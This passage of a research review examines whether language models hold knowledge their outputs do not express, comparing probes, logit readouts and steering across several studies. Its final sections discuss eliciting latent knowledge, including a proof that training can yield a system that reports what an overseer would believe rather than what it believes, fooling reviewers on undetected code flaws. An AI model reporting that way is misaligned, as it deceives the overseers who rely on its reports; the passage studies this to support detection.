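Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions for each of three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The answer to each question was a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them. If the correct answer wasn't in the sample, they added it to the candidates.

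The internal method was a linear probe on the model's state after it had read the question and a candidate answer. The three output methods were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. None of the output methods was trained on labels, and the third did better than the other two in every comparison.

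The probe had a higher average K than the best output method for every model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 percent, but it was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. Llama's gap was small because Llama was fairly good at judging proposed answers. Its gap would be considerably larger if the probability of generating an answer were the only output measure.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9 percent of all questions, the probe still ranked the known answer above every wrong one. Counting only cases where the model gave the known answer a probability below 1 percent lowers the figure to 7.2 percent. The reason for the drop is unclear, since an answer with a probability of 1 percent or more would almost certainly have appeared in 1,000 samples.

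Ranking candidates by the probability that the model generates them is almost bound to fail on questions where the correct answer was added by hand, because the model hardly ever generates that answer and tends to generate the wrong ones. This matters less for the reported gaps, because they compare the probe with the model's judgement of proposed answers.

The probe could also have learned to prefer names that look like database entries. The known answers came from a database, and the probe's correct training examples matched the database's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes answers more random. Testing a probe that sees only the answers, without the questions, would show how much this helps. Question difficulty, the main confounder in *Masked by Consensus*, can't explain the result, because K only compares answers to the same question.

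The probe's advantage was small when it could choose only among answers the model had generated. The sampled answer with the highest probe score was right for 23.7 percent of questions on average, compared with 22.3 percent for the most probable sampled answer and 21.2 percent for the answer produced by always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers added the correct answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0 percent. Much of its advantage therefore comes from recognising correct answers that the model doesn't produce.

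K depends only on the order of the scores, so using labels to recalibrate a single output score would leave K unchanged. But labels could also be used to train a decoder that combines the three output scores, and the study does not include one. The measured gap may therefore include information available from the output scores in combination, as well as information that is easy to read only from the internal states.

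The definition of hidden knowledge must also limit the methods used to read the output. The full token distribution almost determines the prompt, so an unlimited decoder of token probabilities could match practically any probe, and no model would count as having hidden knowledge. The result of Gekhman and colleagues therefore depends on the three methods they used to read the output.

### What it would take to express the result in bits

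K ignores how confident a method is, so it isn't a measure of information in bits. A relative gap in K is also hard to interpret because random scores already give a K of about 0.5.

Suppose someone sees a correct and an incorrect answer in random order. Identifying the correct one takes 1 bit. If they know only which answer a method prefers and the fraction of the time it is right, K, the method saves 1 − h(K) bits, where h is the entropy of a yes/no event. Raising K from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the saving from 0 to 0.12 bits, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.84 increases the saving from 0.03 to 0.37 bits. Both are relative gaps of 40 percent in K, but the second is almost three times as large in bits.

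A better conversion would use the scores themselves. It would need every candidate's label, probe score and output scores, grouped by question. If a method gives two answers the scores s₁ and s₂, we could predict that the first is correct with probability σ(a(s₁ − s₂)). We would fit the number a on some questions and measure the log loss on others, giving each question equal weight. Subtracting this loss from 1 bit gives the method's saving per pair. We could fit a decoder that combines all three output scores in the same way, with one weight for each score.

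Scoring the candidates one at a time would be less informative. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so the label "correct" or "incorrect" has an entropy of only 0.12 bits per candidate, and no method could save more than that.

### Training decoders on both sides

Ravulapalli and Chadha used the same labels to train two linear decoders, one on the final state of Pythia-1.4B and the other on its logits for 25 candidate words. Their prompts assigned some of these words to six names and, after distracting text, asked for the word that belonged to one of them. The researchers then compared the decoders' log losses on 250 test prompts.

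Positive differences in this table favour the state decoder, and negative ones favour the logit decoder.

| Training step and test items | Items | Difference in log loss | 95% interval | Accuracy, state / logits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, model's errors | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 | 4.7 / 2.6 |
| 143,000, model's errors | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 | 14.0 / 18.1 |
| 143,000, all items | 250 | 0.096 | −0.051 to 0.238 | |

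At the end of training, the experiment detected no advantage for the state decoder. At the early checkpoint, the logits did clearly better, but probably more because of the decoders than because of the model. Random guessing is right 4 percent of the time, so neither decoder had learned much. The state decoder's loss was much higher because it gave high probability to wrong answers.

We would expect this from so little training data. Each decoder trained on 500 examples, 20 for each word, but the logit decoder had 625 weights and the state decoder had about 51,000. A linear decoder of the final state can reproduce any linear decoder of the logits, so the state decoder's large deficit suggests that it overfit or generalized poorly to the new wording of the test prompts.

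The interval for the late result includes a state advantage of up to 0.16 on the errors and 0.24 on all items, so the result doesn't show that the logits contain everything the state does. The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test items, and the experiment used one model, one training seed and one test template.

In another of their measurements on the same model, a probe on a layer chosen separately for each checkpoint identified the right word on 225 of the final model's 272 errors (83 percent), compared with 14 percent for the final-state decoder above. The two figures come from different prompts and training procedures, but the choice of layer also matters. In a separate comparison across all items, probes at the end of training were right about 70 percent of the time on the best layer and 38 percent on the last. Much of the decline in linear probe accuracy therefore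 occurs before the final state. The experiment with two decoders measures only the step from the final state to the candidate logits.

*What do your logits know?* also trained probes on both hidden states and outputs, with far more data. The probes had to identify the type of noise in a picture, properties of the object in the question, and properties of other objects that the question didn't mention. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes, using the best layer for the hidden-state probes.

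| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Hidden state | "Yes" and "no" logits | Top 30–40 logits | Top 500–600 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object (accuracy) | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Size of the object (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 |

The gap between the hidden state and the output is very large with only two logits. It almost disappears for colour and size with several hundred logits, but not for the number of other objects. LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B showed the same pattern. The question sometimes includes the colour, which explains part of the colour result, but the logits also predicted properties that were not in the question.

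With a simulated interface that returns only the top 20 logits, the accuracy for colour in Qwen was at most 0.48. These results are about information in general and don't show whether the model knows the answer when it answers incorrectly.

### Adding the output to the probe

A joint probe can test whether the output contains information that the internal state lacks. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, ran this test on six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They took 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers, made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies. They then tested the probe on sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

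The output measure was the average log-probability the model gives each token in a sentence. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than this measure on all three benchmarks. Adding the log-probability to the probe as an extra input didn't consistently improve performance. The output therefore seems to add little information about grammaticality beyond what a linear probe can get from the internal state.

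A linear regression on the last state explained between 51 and 68 percent of the variance in log-probability, which suggests that the state holds information about the output. The log-probability isn't a linear function of that state, because it adds up predictions made at every earlier token, so a joint probe could have found new information in the log-probability.

The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.47). The probe is meant to capture whether a sentence is grammatical, while log-probability reflects how likely the sentence is to occur. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so a good language model should give it a reasonable probability. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, log-probability did better than the probe.

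The scoring method can also affect whether the internal state or the output performs better. Wang and colleagues scored the same Dutch sentences in two ways. When grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were compared across the whole benchmark, the English-trained probe had a higher AUC than log-probability for all four models tested. Within pairs of minimally different sentences, log-probability was more accurate than the probe at identifying the grammatical one. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUC was 0.73 for the probe and 0.63 for log-probability, while accuracy within pairs was 0.84 for the probe and 0.86 for log-probability. Rare words and unusual topics can lower a sentence's probability, and these effects largely cancel within a pair.

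The study compares a probe trained to detect damaged sentences with an output not trained to judge grammar. As with K, recalibrating the output with labels wouldn't change its AUC. A decoder given the probability of every word might do better, since a sudden drop could show where a sentence goes wrong.

### Readers that don't use task labels

The swapped readouts of He and colleagues were trained only to predict text, so labels don't give the internal side of the comparison an advantage. Even choosing the best of 32 checkpoints after seeing the results adds at most 5 bits of information about the task, far less than a probe can learn from hundreds of labels.

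The researchers tested the swap on Wikipedia text in nine languages. The readout from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B lowered next-token loss by 1.50 nats (2.16 bits) on states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) on states from step 512. In every language, an intermediate readout did better than the state's own, even after the researchers rotated the readouts to match each other. A readout that the model learned soon afterward could therefore use some of the information that the early model failed to express.

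To test whether slow learning in the readout causes this gap, He and colleagues trained models that differed in the readout's learning rate. When the readout learned at a quarter of the normal rate, the step-512 readout lowered the loss on step-256 states by 0.91 nats. When it learned at four times the normal rate, each checkpoint's own readout worked best. All the models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Each model was trained once and had 31 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

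This measures the part of the gap that an immature readout causes, which appears mostly early in training. Later, the readout from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one decodes a state best, and the model's answers come to match the probe's on several tasks.

The native readout can also be applied to earlier layers, which is known as the *logit lens*. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, use it to detect questions that a given passage doesn't answer. At each layer ℓ, they measure how much the passage C lowers the average log loss on the words of the question Q:

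I_ℓ = H_ℓ(Q | ∅) − H_ℓ(Q | C)

*Layer-wise usable information* is usable information summed over all of a model's layers. In tests on Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions about passages, this sum reportedly detected unanswerable questions better than the value at the last layer alone and better than several measures of uncertainty in the model's outputs. The value rose and fell from layer to layer, so differences in earlier layers might not appear at the last one.

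In one example, a story gives a fish's name, Asta, but doesn't say whether the characters were excited. Without an instruction, the answerable question about the name scored −6.8 and the unanswerable one about excitement scored −7.7. With an instruction asking whether the question was answerable, the scores were 0.2 and −0.4. The unanswerable question scored lower each time, but the instruction changed the scores much more than answerability did. A threshold chosen for one prompt may therefore fail for another.

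Negative values show that this measure isn't V-information as Xu and colleagues define it, because the frozen model violates optional ignorance. It also measures information about the question's words, while the label to be detected is whether the passage answers the question. Summing over layers can count the same information dozens of times. The sum may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model holds about answerability or how many of them its output lacks.

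### When readouts of the same state disagree

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects that left out the objects' names. The study recorded each model's state just before the model should produce the name, then read that state in several ways.

The similarity readout compares this state with the states the model computes after reading the correct name and ten control names, which are similar to the correct name in length and about as familiar to the model. The readout scores 1 if the correct name is the closest match, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. All of the scores below use this scale, on which guessing averages 0.27. *Patchscopes* inserts the state into a separate prompt and runs the rest of the model from there. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to the state.

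| Readout | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, best layer | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Patchscopes, best layer | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Logit lens, three quarters of the way through | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Logit lens, last layer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Someone using only Patchscopes would conclude that the states hold almost no information about the name, while someone using similarity would conclude the opposite.

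At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's output. This output ranked the correct name about as well as the best similarity readout in Qwen and better in the other two models. So the internal states had no clear advantage over the output by this measure, averaged over all the objects. Yet Qwen reliably produced the name for only 30 of the 200 objects. Producing a whole name from the full vocabulary is much harder than ranking its first token above those of ten other names.

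The study also looked at objects that a model couldn't name even though it could select the right description when given the name. It matched 15, 30 and 34 of these, for the three models, with similar objects that the model did name. The similarity scores of the two groups didn't differ significantly in any model, but with so few pairs this doesn't show that the groups are equal. Cárdenas Piepereit also copied the states from each description into a neutral prompt. Relative to states copied from other descriptions, the correct name gained 1.5 to 2.5 nats less for the objects the model couldn't name than for those it could. Name information may therefore be weaker, but not absent, when naming fails.

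### Where the findings conflict

| Study | Reader of internal states | Output measure | Baseline or control | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Linear probe, best layer | Three scores for each answer, without training | Other answers to the same question | Probe ranks answers better, by 40% on average |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Linear decoder, final state | Linear decoder of 25 candidate logits | Same labels for both decoders, new prompt templates | No state advantage detected late in training |
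| *What do your logits know?* | Linear probe, best layer | Linear probes on 2 to about 600 logits | Guessing | Gap large with 2 logits, small for many properties with hundreds |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear probe, selected layer | Average log-probability of the sentence | Plausibility test, joint probe | Probe better on English grammar, worse on plausibility; output adds little to it |
| He and colleagues | Linear probe, readouts from other checkpoints | Model's own readout | Prompt tokens, random features, rotated readouts | Outputs lag behind states early in training |
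| Kim and colleagues | Model's own readout at every layer | Last layer, uncertainty of outputs | The question without its passage | Sum over layers reported to detect unanswerable questions better |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Similarity, Patchscopes, logit lens | Producing the name | Matched names, other descriptions | Readouts of the same states disagree |

The clearest conflict is that Gekhman and colleagues found a large internal advantage, while Ravulapalli and Chadha detected none. The difference in their measures could explain this. Gekhman and colleagues compared the best layer with untrained output scores, while Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the final state with a trained decoder of the logits. The second comparison leaves out anything that is easier to read in a middle layer or that labels help to extract from the logits. But the tasks also differ, because the first study's task requires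 facts learned in training and the second's requires words from the prompt. Training a decoder on Gekhman and colleagues' three output scores, with the same labels as their probe, would help to separate these explanations.

Studies of how the gap between probes and outputs changes during training also seem to conflict. He and colleagues found that the gap mostly closes after early training. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe identified the right word on 75 of Pythia-1.4B's 330 errors at step 1,000, but on 225 of its 272 errors at the end. The grammatical information that He and colleagues studied was already easy to read at step 512, so the model's outputs had to catch up. The words in Ravulapalli and Chadha's task became readable only later. The measures also differ, since He and colleagues compare accuracy on all items, while Ravulapalli and Chadha consider only the model's errors.

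In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. Measurement choices don't obviously explain this difference, since both models had the same kind of probe, the same output methods and nearly the same questions. Part of it could still come from expressing each gap relative to a different starting score. The researchers suggest that differences in training data, training methods or architecture are responsible, but they didn't test these explanations.

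## When readable information counts as knowledge

We could say that a model internally knows something, to some degree, when a limited reader can predict it better from the model's states than from a suitable baseline. For example, a linear reader might save 0.4 bits more per argument when predicting validity from layer 16 than from the argument's words. There is a good case for this use of "know". Usable information comes in degrees, so it can describe a model that has only partly worked out an answer. Other researchers can test such a claim by fitting the same kind of reader to new items. The definition also requires specifying the reader, a detail that most claims about what a model "really" knows leave out, and it still applies when the model's answers are wrong or missing.

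### Knowledge relative to a reader

The most obvious objection is that the answer depends on what reads the state. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show how much two readers can disagree. They studied Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. In some solutions, a single step had made a correct answer almost unreachable. Others were near misses, where new continuations still sometimes reached the correct answer, even from the last point tested.

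A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right scored a solution with a fatal step above a near miss 76 percent of the time. A second probe, trained on the same layers but with the success rates of continuations as labels, did so only 40 percent of the time. The two probes also differed in their attention pattern and training schedule, so the choice of V alone doesn't explain the reversal. But a researcher with only one of the probes could easily have reported its ranking as the model's own confidence.

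We could treat knowledge as relative to a reader, so that a model might know something for linear readers but not for some weaker family of readers. This is consistent, and researchers who used different readers would no longer contradict each other. But "the model knows X" would then be incomplete unless we named the reader. The most powerful reader can't be the default, because it can recover everything the prompt determines.

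Another option is to report usable information as a curve over readers of increasing power. In the earlier XOR example, the curve would rise from 0 bits for a linear reader to 1 bit for a two-layer reader, which is more informative than either value alone. But families of readers don't form a single scale, since probes of similar size can differ greatly in what they can read, as Sun and colleagues found with digits. The values for the most powerful readers also reflect the prompt more than the model, so deciding whether the model knows something still requires a cutoff.

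A third reply is to use the model's own later layers as the reader, since the claim is about what the model knows. Taken literally, this means the model can never know more than it outputs, because the remaining layers are a fixed function that computes the output from the state. To allow for hidden knowledge, we have to permit some small change, such as a simple map between layers, a different prompt or an edit to the state. Choosing which changes to permit is again a choice of reader, but it ties the claim more closely to the model, provided the changes are too small to supply the answer themselves. This seems the best basis for claims about what a model knows, while a curve is the better way to report a measurement.

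### Readable but idle

Information can also be readable without the model using it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between carrying information and representing. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of its age. Replacing mutual information with V-information doesn't capture this distinction, because the rings are easy to count.

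Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state R of a system S to represent a feature z:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: S can exploit that information.
- Behavior: exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behavior.
- Role: R plays a causal role in the mechanisms that produce this behavior.

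Exploitability requires S to be able to use the state in a way that fits the state's content. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. A person can exploit the map's information about the streets if they can navigate by it, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The information condition requires only that mutual information be above zero. The injectivity theorem implies that a language model's state almost always meets this condition for any feature that varies and is determined by the prompt, so whether all four conditions are met depends almost entirely on the other three.

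Yetman acknowledges that a probe may read something that the model's later layers can't use. He responds by proposing small probes, because a large network can learn any function that a small linear probe can. This supports the claim that the model could learn to use the information with further training, but it doesn't show that the existing layers, whose weights are fixed, can use it now. To show that, as Yetman also says, researchers need to change R and see whether the behavior changes to match.

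Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) gives three criteria for representation. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use this information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding ties representation to a particular task, while Yetman, who compares the two accounts, wants it to explain behavior across many tasks. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because whether an accurate map leads to success depends on how someone uses it.

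There is a good reason to keep it for claims about knowledge. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network with an internal variable that normally indicates whether two faces have the same expression. If the variable indicates "same" for different expressions and this causes the network to give the wrong label, it is natural to say that the variable misrepresents the faces. V-information can't capture this kind of error. Suppose a unit is 1 for false statements and 0 for true ones, but the later layers treat 1 as true. A linear reader gets a full bit about the truth because it learns from its training labels which value corresponds to true statements. But the model gets every statement wrong, and we would call it systematically mistaken.

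### What steering shows

Researchers can test whether a model uses readable information by *steering*, which means adding a vector to a state and running the remaining layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this on the items where Pythia models had picked the wrong word for a name. They used the probe's weights to find the direction from the model's wrong word to a target word, scaled it to half the length of the state vector and added it at one layer. The target was either the correct word or the word the probe read from the state. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same length.

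| Model and training step | Errors | Repaired with correct word as target | Repaired with probe's word as target | Repaired with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
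| Pythia-6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

When a repair pushes the state towards the correct word, the researchers have supplied the answer, so success shows only that the later layers respond to such directions, not that the model held the answer. Repairs that use the probe's word are better evidence, because nobody supplies the answer for the test items. On 64 percent of Pythia-1.4B's errors at the end of training, the state contained enough readable information to choose a target, and pushing the state towards it produced the correct answer. As Ravulapalli and Chadha stress, this doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

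Repairs with the probe's word became more common at least partly because the probe chose better targets, though the model may also have become easier to steer. Steering towards the probe's word and steering towards the correct word are the same intervention when the probe is right, so their repair counts can differ only on errors where it is wrong. At step 8,000, the correct word repaired 183 more errors than the probe's word, so the probe was right on at most 39 percent of the errors. At the end of training, it was right on at least 61 percent, assuming that steering towards a wrong word repairs errors no more often than steering in a random direction does.

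The wrong answers that steering corrects must also be weighed against the correct answers it changes to wrong ones. Over all test items, steering with the probe's word lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 percent at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3 to 75.3 percent at the end of training.

Steering along a readable direction sometimes has no effect. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained probes to read whether a mathematics problem is solvable. Steering along the probe directions made two Qwen models more likely to call unsolvable problems unsolvable. At high strengths, unrestricted steering also made Qwen3-4B give up on roughly 60 to 80 percent of solvable problems, up from 1 percent. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same method moved the models' states along the probe directions but didn't detectably change how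 often they called problems unsolvable at any strength.

Solvability was readable in these two models, but they apparently did not use it along the directions the probes found. They may still use the same information along another direction, because a probe is only trained to find a direction that predicts the label.

### Steering towards answers that no probe could read

The opposite can also happen. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied *function vectors*, which carry a task from one prompt to another. Nadaf made each vector by averaging a model's states over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the state for a new prompt often makes the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital.

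He tested 12 tasks on six models, for a total of 72 combinations. In ten of them, steering produced the right answer more than 10 percent of the time, but the logit lens failed at every layer, meaning that its ten highest-scoring tokens included the right one at most 10 percent of the time. Only three combinations showed the reverse, a readable answer with failed steering. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, while the lens had it in the top ten for at most 5.6 percent of countries. A two-layer probe could read the answers in five of the ten combinations where steering worked and the lens failed, including this one, but every decoder failed in the other five.

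Three of those five are weak evidence, because the task was to name an object's colour. There are so few colours that a control probe trained on shuffled labels had the right one in its top ten 88 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 82 to 88 percent for the real probe. The test therefore could not have detected the information even if the states contained it. Log loss would have had a better chance. The scoring also favours steering, which counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated words, while the lens was scored only on the next token.

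The decoders read states from prompts without steering. The function vector specifies the task for the later layers, which can then retrieve or compute an answer that was not yet in the state. A model's weights can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France without that fact appearing in the model's state for a given prompt. A probe measures what the model has already retrieved or computed at that point, so a low score isn't evidence that the model lacks the fact.

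### What is true and what the model will say

A probe trained on true answers may be reading something else correlated with them. The closest candidate is the answer the model is about to give. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of balanced yes/no questions, both when the correct answer is yes and when it is no. Predicting the correct answer from the model's answer alone then saves 1 − h(0.8), or about 0.28 bits per question, where h is the binary entropy function. A probe that saves 0.28 bits is therefore no evidence of knowledge beyond the model's answer.

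Xiros and colleagues tried to separate the two in seven models. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lack essential information or contain a contradiction. One variant asks how many licence plates have two different letters that must also be the same, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170.

For each model, they trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a "verbalization" probe to predict whether the model would call it unsolvable. On the licence plates, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalization probe predicted that the model would attempt a solution. They then added a sentence to the prompt saying the problem was very likely unsolvable, and counted how often only one probe's prediction changed on unsolvable problems.

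| Model | Knowledge probe (AUC) | Verbalization probe (AUC) | Cosine between directions | Only verbalization changed (%) | Only knowledge changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 35.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 36.6 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 29.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 44.1 | 8.2 |
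| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 27.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 55.2 | 8.4 |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that the models represent solvability and the coming verdict separately, and that prompts mainly change the verdict. The results fit this view, but part of the pattern follows from how they trained the probes. They trained both on states pooled across prompts. A problem's solvability is the same under every prompt, so the knowledge probe learned to ignore the prompt, while the verbalization probe had to track how the verdict changed with it. We would therefore expect the knowledge probe's output to change less often between prompts even if the model did not represent solvability stably.

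The cosines are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two knowledge probes trained on different samples would be. The knowledge probe might also detect traces of the editing that made the problems unsolvable. A text baseline could check for this.

Conditional V-information, using the model's upcoming verdict as the baseline, gives a more direct test. The 0.28 bits in the 80 percent example would then count as zero.

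### Rewording and irrelevant changes

Someone who knows a fact should still know it when the question is reworded or an irrelevant detail changes. V-information doesn't guarantee this, because it is an average over one distribution of items. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why with two scores. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have a perfect AUC. But the second score also changes when only the opinion of the food changes. Log loss doesn't distinguish the scores either, because a reader of either one can achieve an arbitrarily small loss.

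Klein trained linear probes to predict the opinion of service in reviews where the opinions of food and service agreed 90 percent of the time. He then tested them on pairs of reviews that differed in the opinion of the food but not of the service. Nine probes on Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the most accurate one. Changing the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between good and bad service. For Gemma-2-9B, the range was 25 to 63 percent. Klein also tested equally accurate probes that separated surgeons from nurses in biographies. On Qwen, changing only the person's gender moved their scores by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between the two professions.

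More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to such changes, since the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. The training data mattered most. When food and service were uncorrelated in training, the systematic effect shrank considerably, though individual scores still moved. Choosing probes by their accuracy on reviews where food and service disagreed also helped. Combined with a method that removes food directions before training, this selection lowered sensitivity on Qwen from 0.69 to 0.34 while reducing AUC by less than 0.01.

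The study covers only linear probes, two models and a few irrelevant features that Klein chose in advance. It relied on two language models to judge whether the edits had changed anything else. It measures what the probes respond to in the text, so it doesn't show that the models themselves confuse food with service.

Negation is a harder test for factual claims. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the states of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model to separate true statements from false ones. According to Yetman, the probes did well on the original statements, but some fell below chance on negated versions. As a simple case, suppose a unit is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, but the signs are reversed for negated statements. On either kind of statement alone, a linear reader gets 1 bit about the truth. On an even mixture of the two, a linear reader given both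 this unit and a negation indicator gets no information about the truth, for the same reason as in the XOR example.

To claim that a model knows something, we should fit one reader and require it to save bits on every kind of rewording. Fitting a new reader to each wording would hide a reader's failure to carry over from plain statements to negated ones, and averaging over mostly unnegated statements would nearly hide it.

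### When nobody has the labels

All these measures require correct labels, which may not exist where hidden knowledge would matter most, such as a flaw in computer code that no reviewer can find. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers can't observe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem as a causal model of the world that includes the system's answers and the feedback on them. Feedback can depend only on what the developers observe. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. They make several assumptions:

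- The system's model contains the same variables as the true one, so it has no concepts that the developers lack.
- The system is never mistaken about what it observes.
- Questions ask only for the value of a variable.
- Training yields a system whose answers earn the most reward possible in every training situation, but favours no such system over another.

Suppose a human engineer rewards a system for correctly judging whether code works, and is always right during training. A system that reports its own belief earns full reward, but so does one that predicts what the engineer would say. They differ only on code that would fool the engineer, which never appears in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that such training can therefore produce the second, dishonest system, but they don't estimate how likely this is. If the engineer instead makes mistakes in training that the system can learn,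 every system that earns the most reward predicts the engineer.

The theorem concerns training a system through feedback on its behavior, so it doesn't directly apply to probing, which reads the internal states of a fixed model. But probing has the same ambiguity. Let Y be whether the code works and Y′ whether the engineer would say it works. If Y and Y′ agree on every labelled item, any probe has the same log loss for both. V-information, conditional V-information and code length are therefore also the same for both, and no measurement on those items can show which of the two the state encodes.

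Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by testing the probe on code with flaws that the engineer misses but the researchers know about, perhaps because they planted them. If the probe is right about this code, it isn't just predicting the engineer's judgment. Concluding that it would also be right about flaws nobody can find is still an extrapolation.

### Definitions with a causal test

Some definitions of latent knowledge require a causal effect as well as readable information. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having latent knowledge of an answer if it outputs something else, but some linear function of its states scores the correct answer above every wrong one. This condition is too easy to satisfy for a single question. Four candidate answers, for example, yield four state vectors, each with thousands of numbers. Unless the vectors are linearly dependent, we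 can find a linear function that gives them any scores we choose, including scores that rank a wrong answer first. The definition can't distinguish anything unless the same function has to work for many questions.

Park and colleagues add a *Causal Knowledge Score* to exclude accidental correlations. It measures how quickly the log-probability of the correct answer y* to question x rises when they push the state h in a direction v:

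score(v) = d/dα log P(y* | x, with h replaced by h + αv), at α = 0

A positive score shows that the output is sensitive to this direction. But for nearly every v, either v or −v has a positive score, even if we replace y* with a wrong answer. Computing the score also requires the correct answer, and Park and colleagues use that answer again to build the steering vector that brings out the "latent" answer. Their reported accuracy of 84.7 percent is therefore hard to interpret as evidence of knowledge. Similarly, Ravulapalli and Chadha's repairs used the correct word as the target and worked on 80 percent of errors at a stage when the probe could identify the correct word on at most 39 percent.

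Harding's use criterion and Yetman's role condition are stricter, because they require the information to contribute to what the model does without any steering. Researchers can test this by removing the information. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023), cited by Xiros and colleagues, found that models became worse at declining unanswerable questions after the directions that separate them from answerable questions were erased.

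If we required such an effect on every item, however, hidden knowledge would be almost impossible by definition, since it concerns cases where the correct information did not determine the answer. A workable condition is that, across a population of questions, the same direction contributes to the model's correct answers and still indicates the correct answer when the model gets similar questions wrong.
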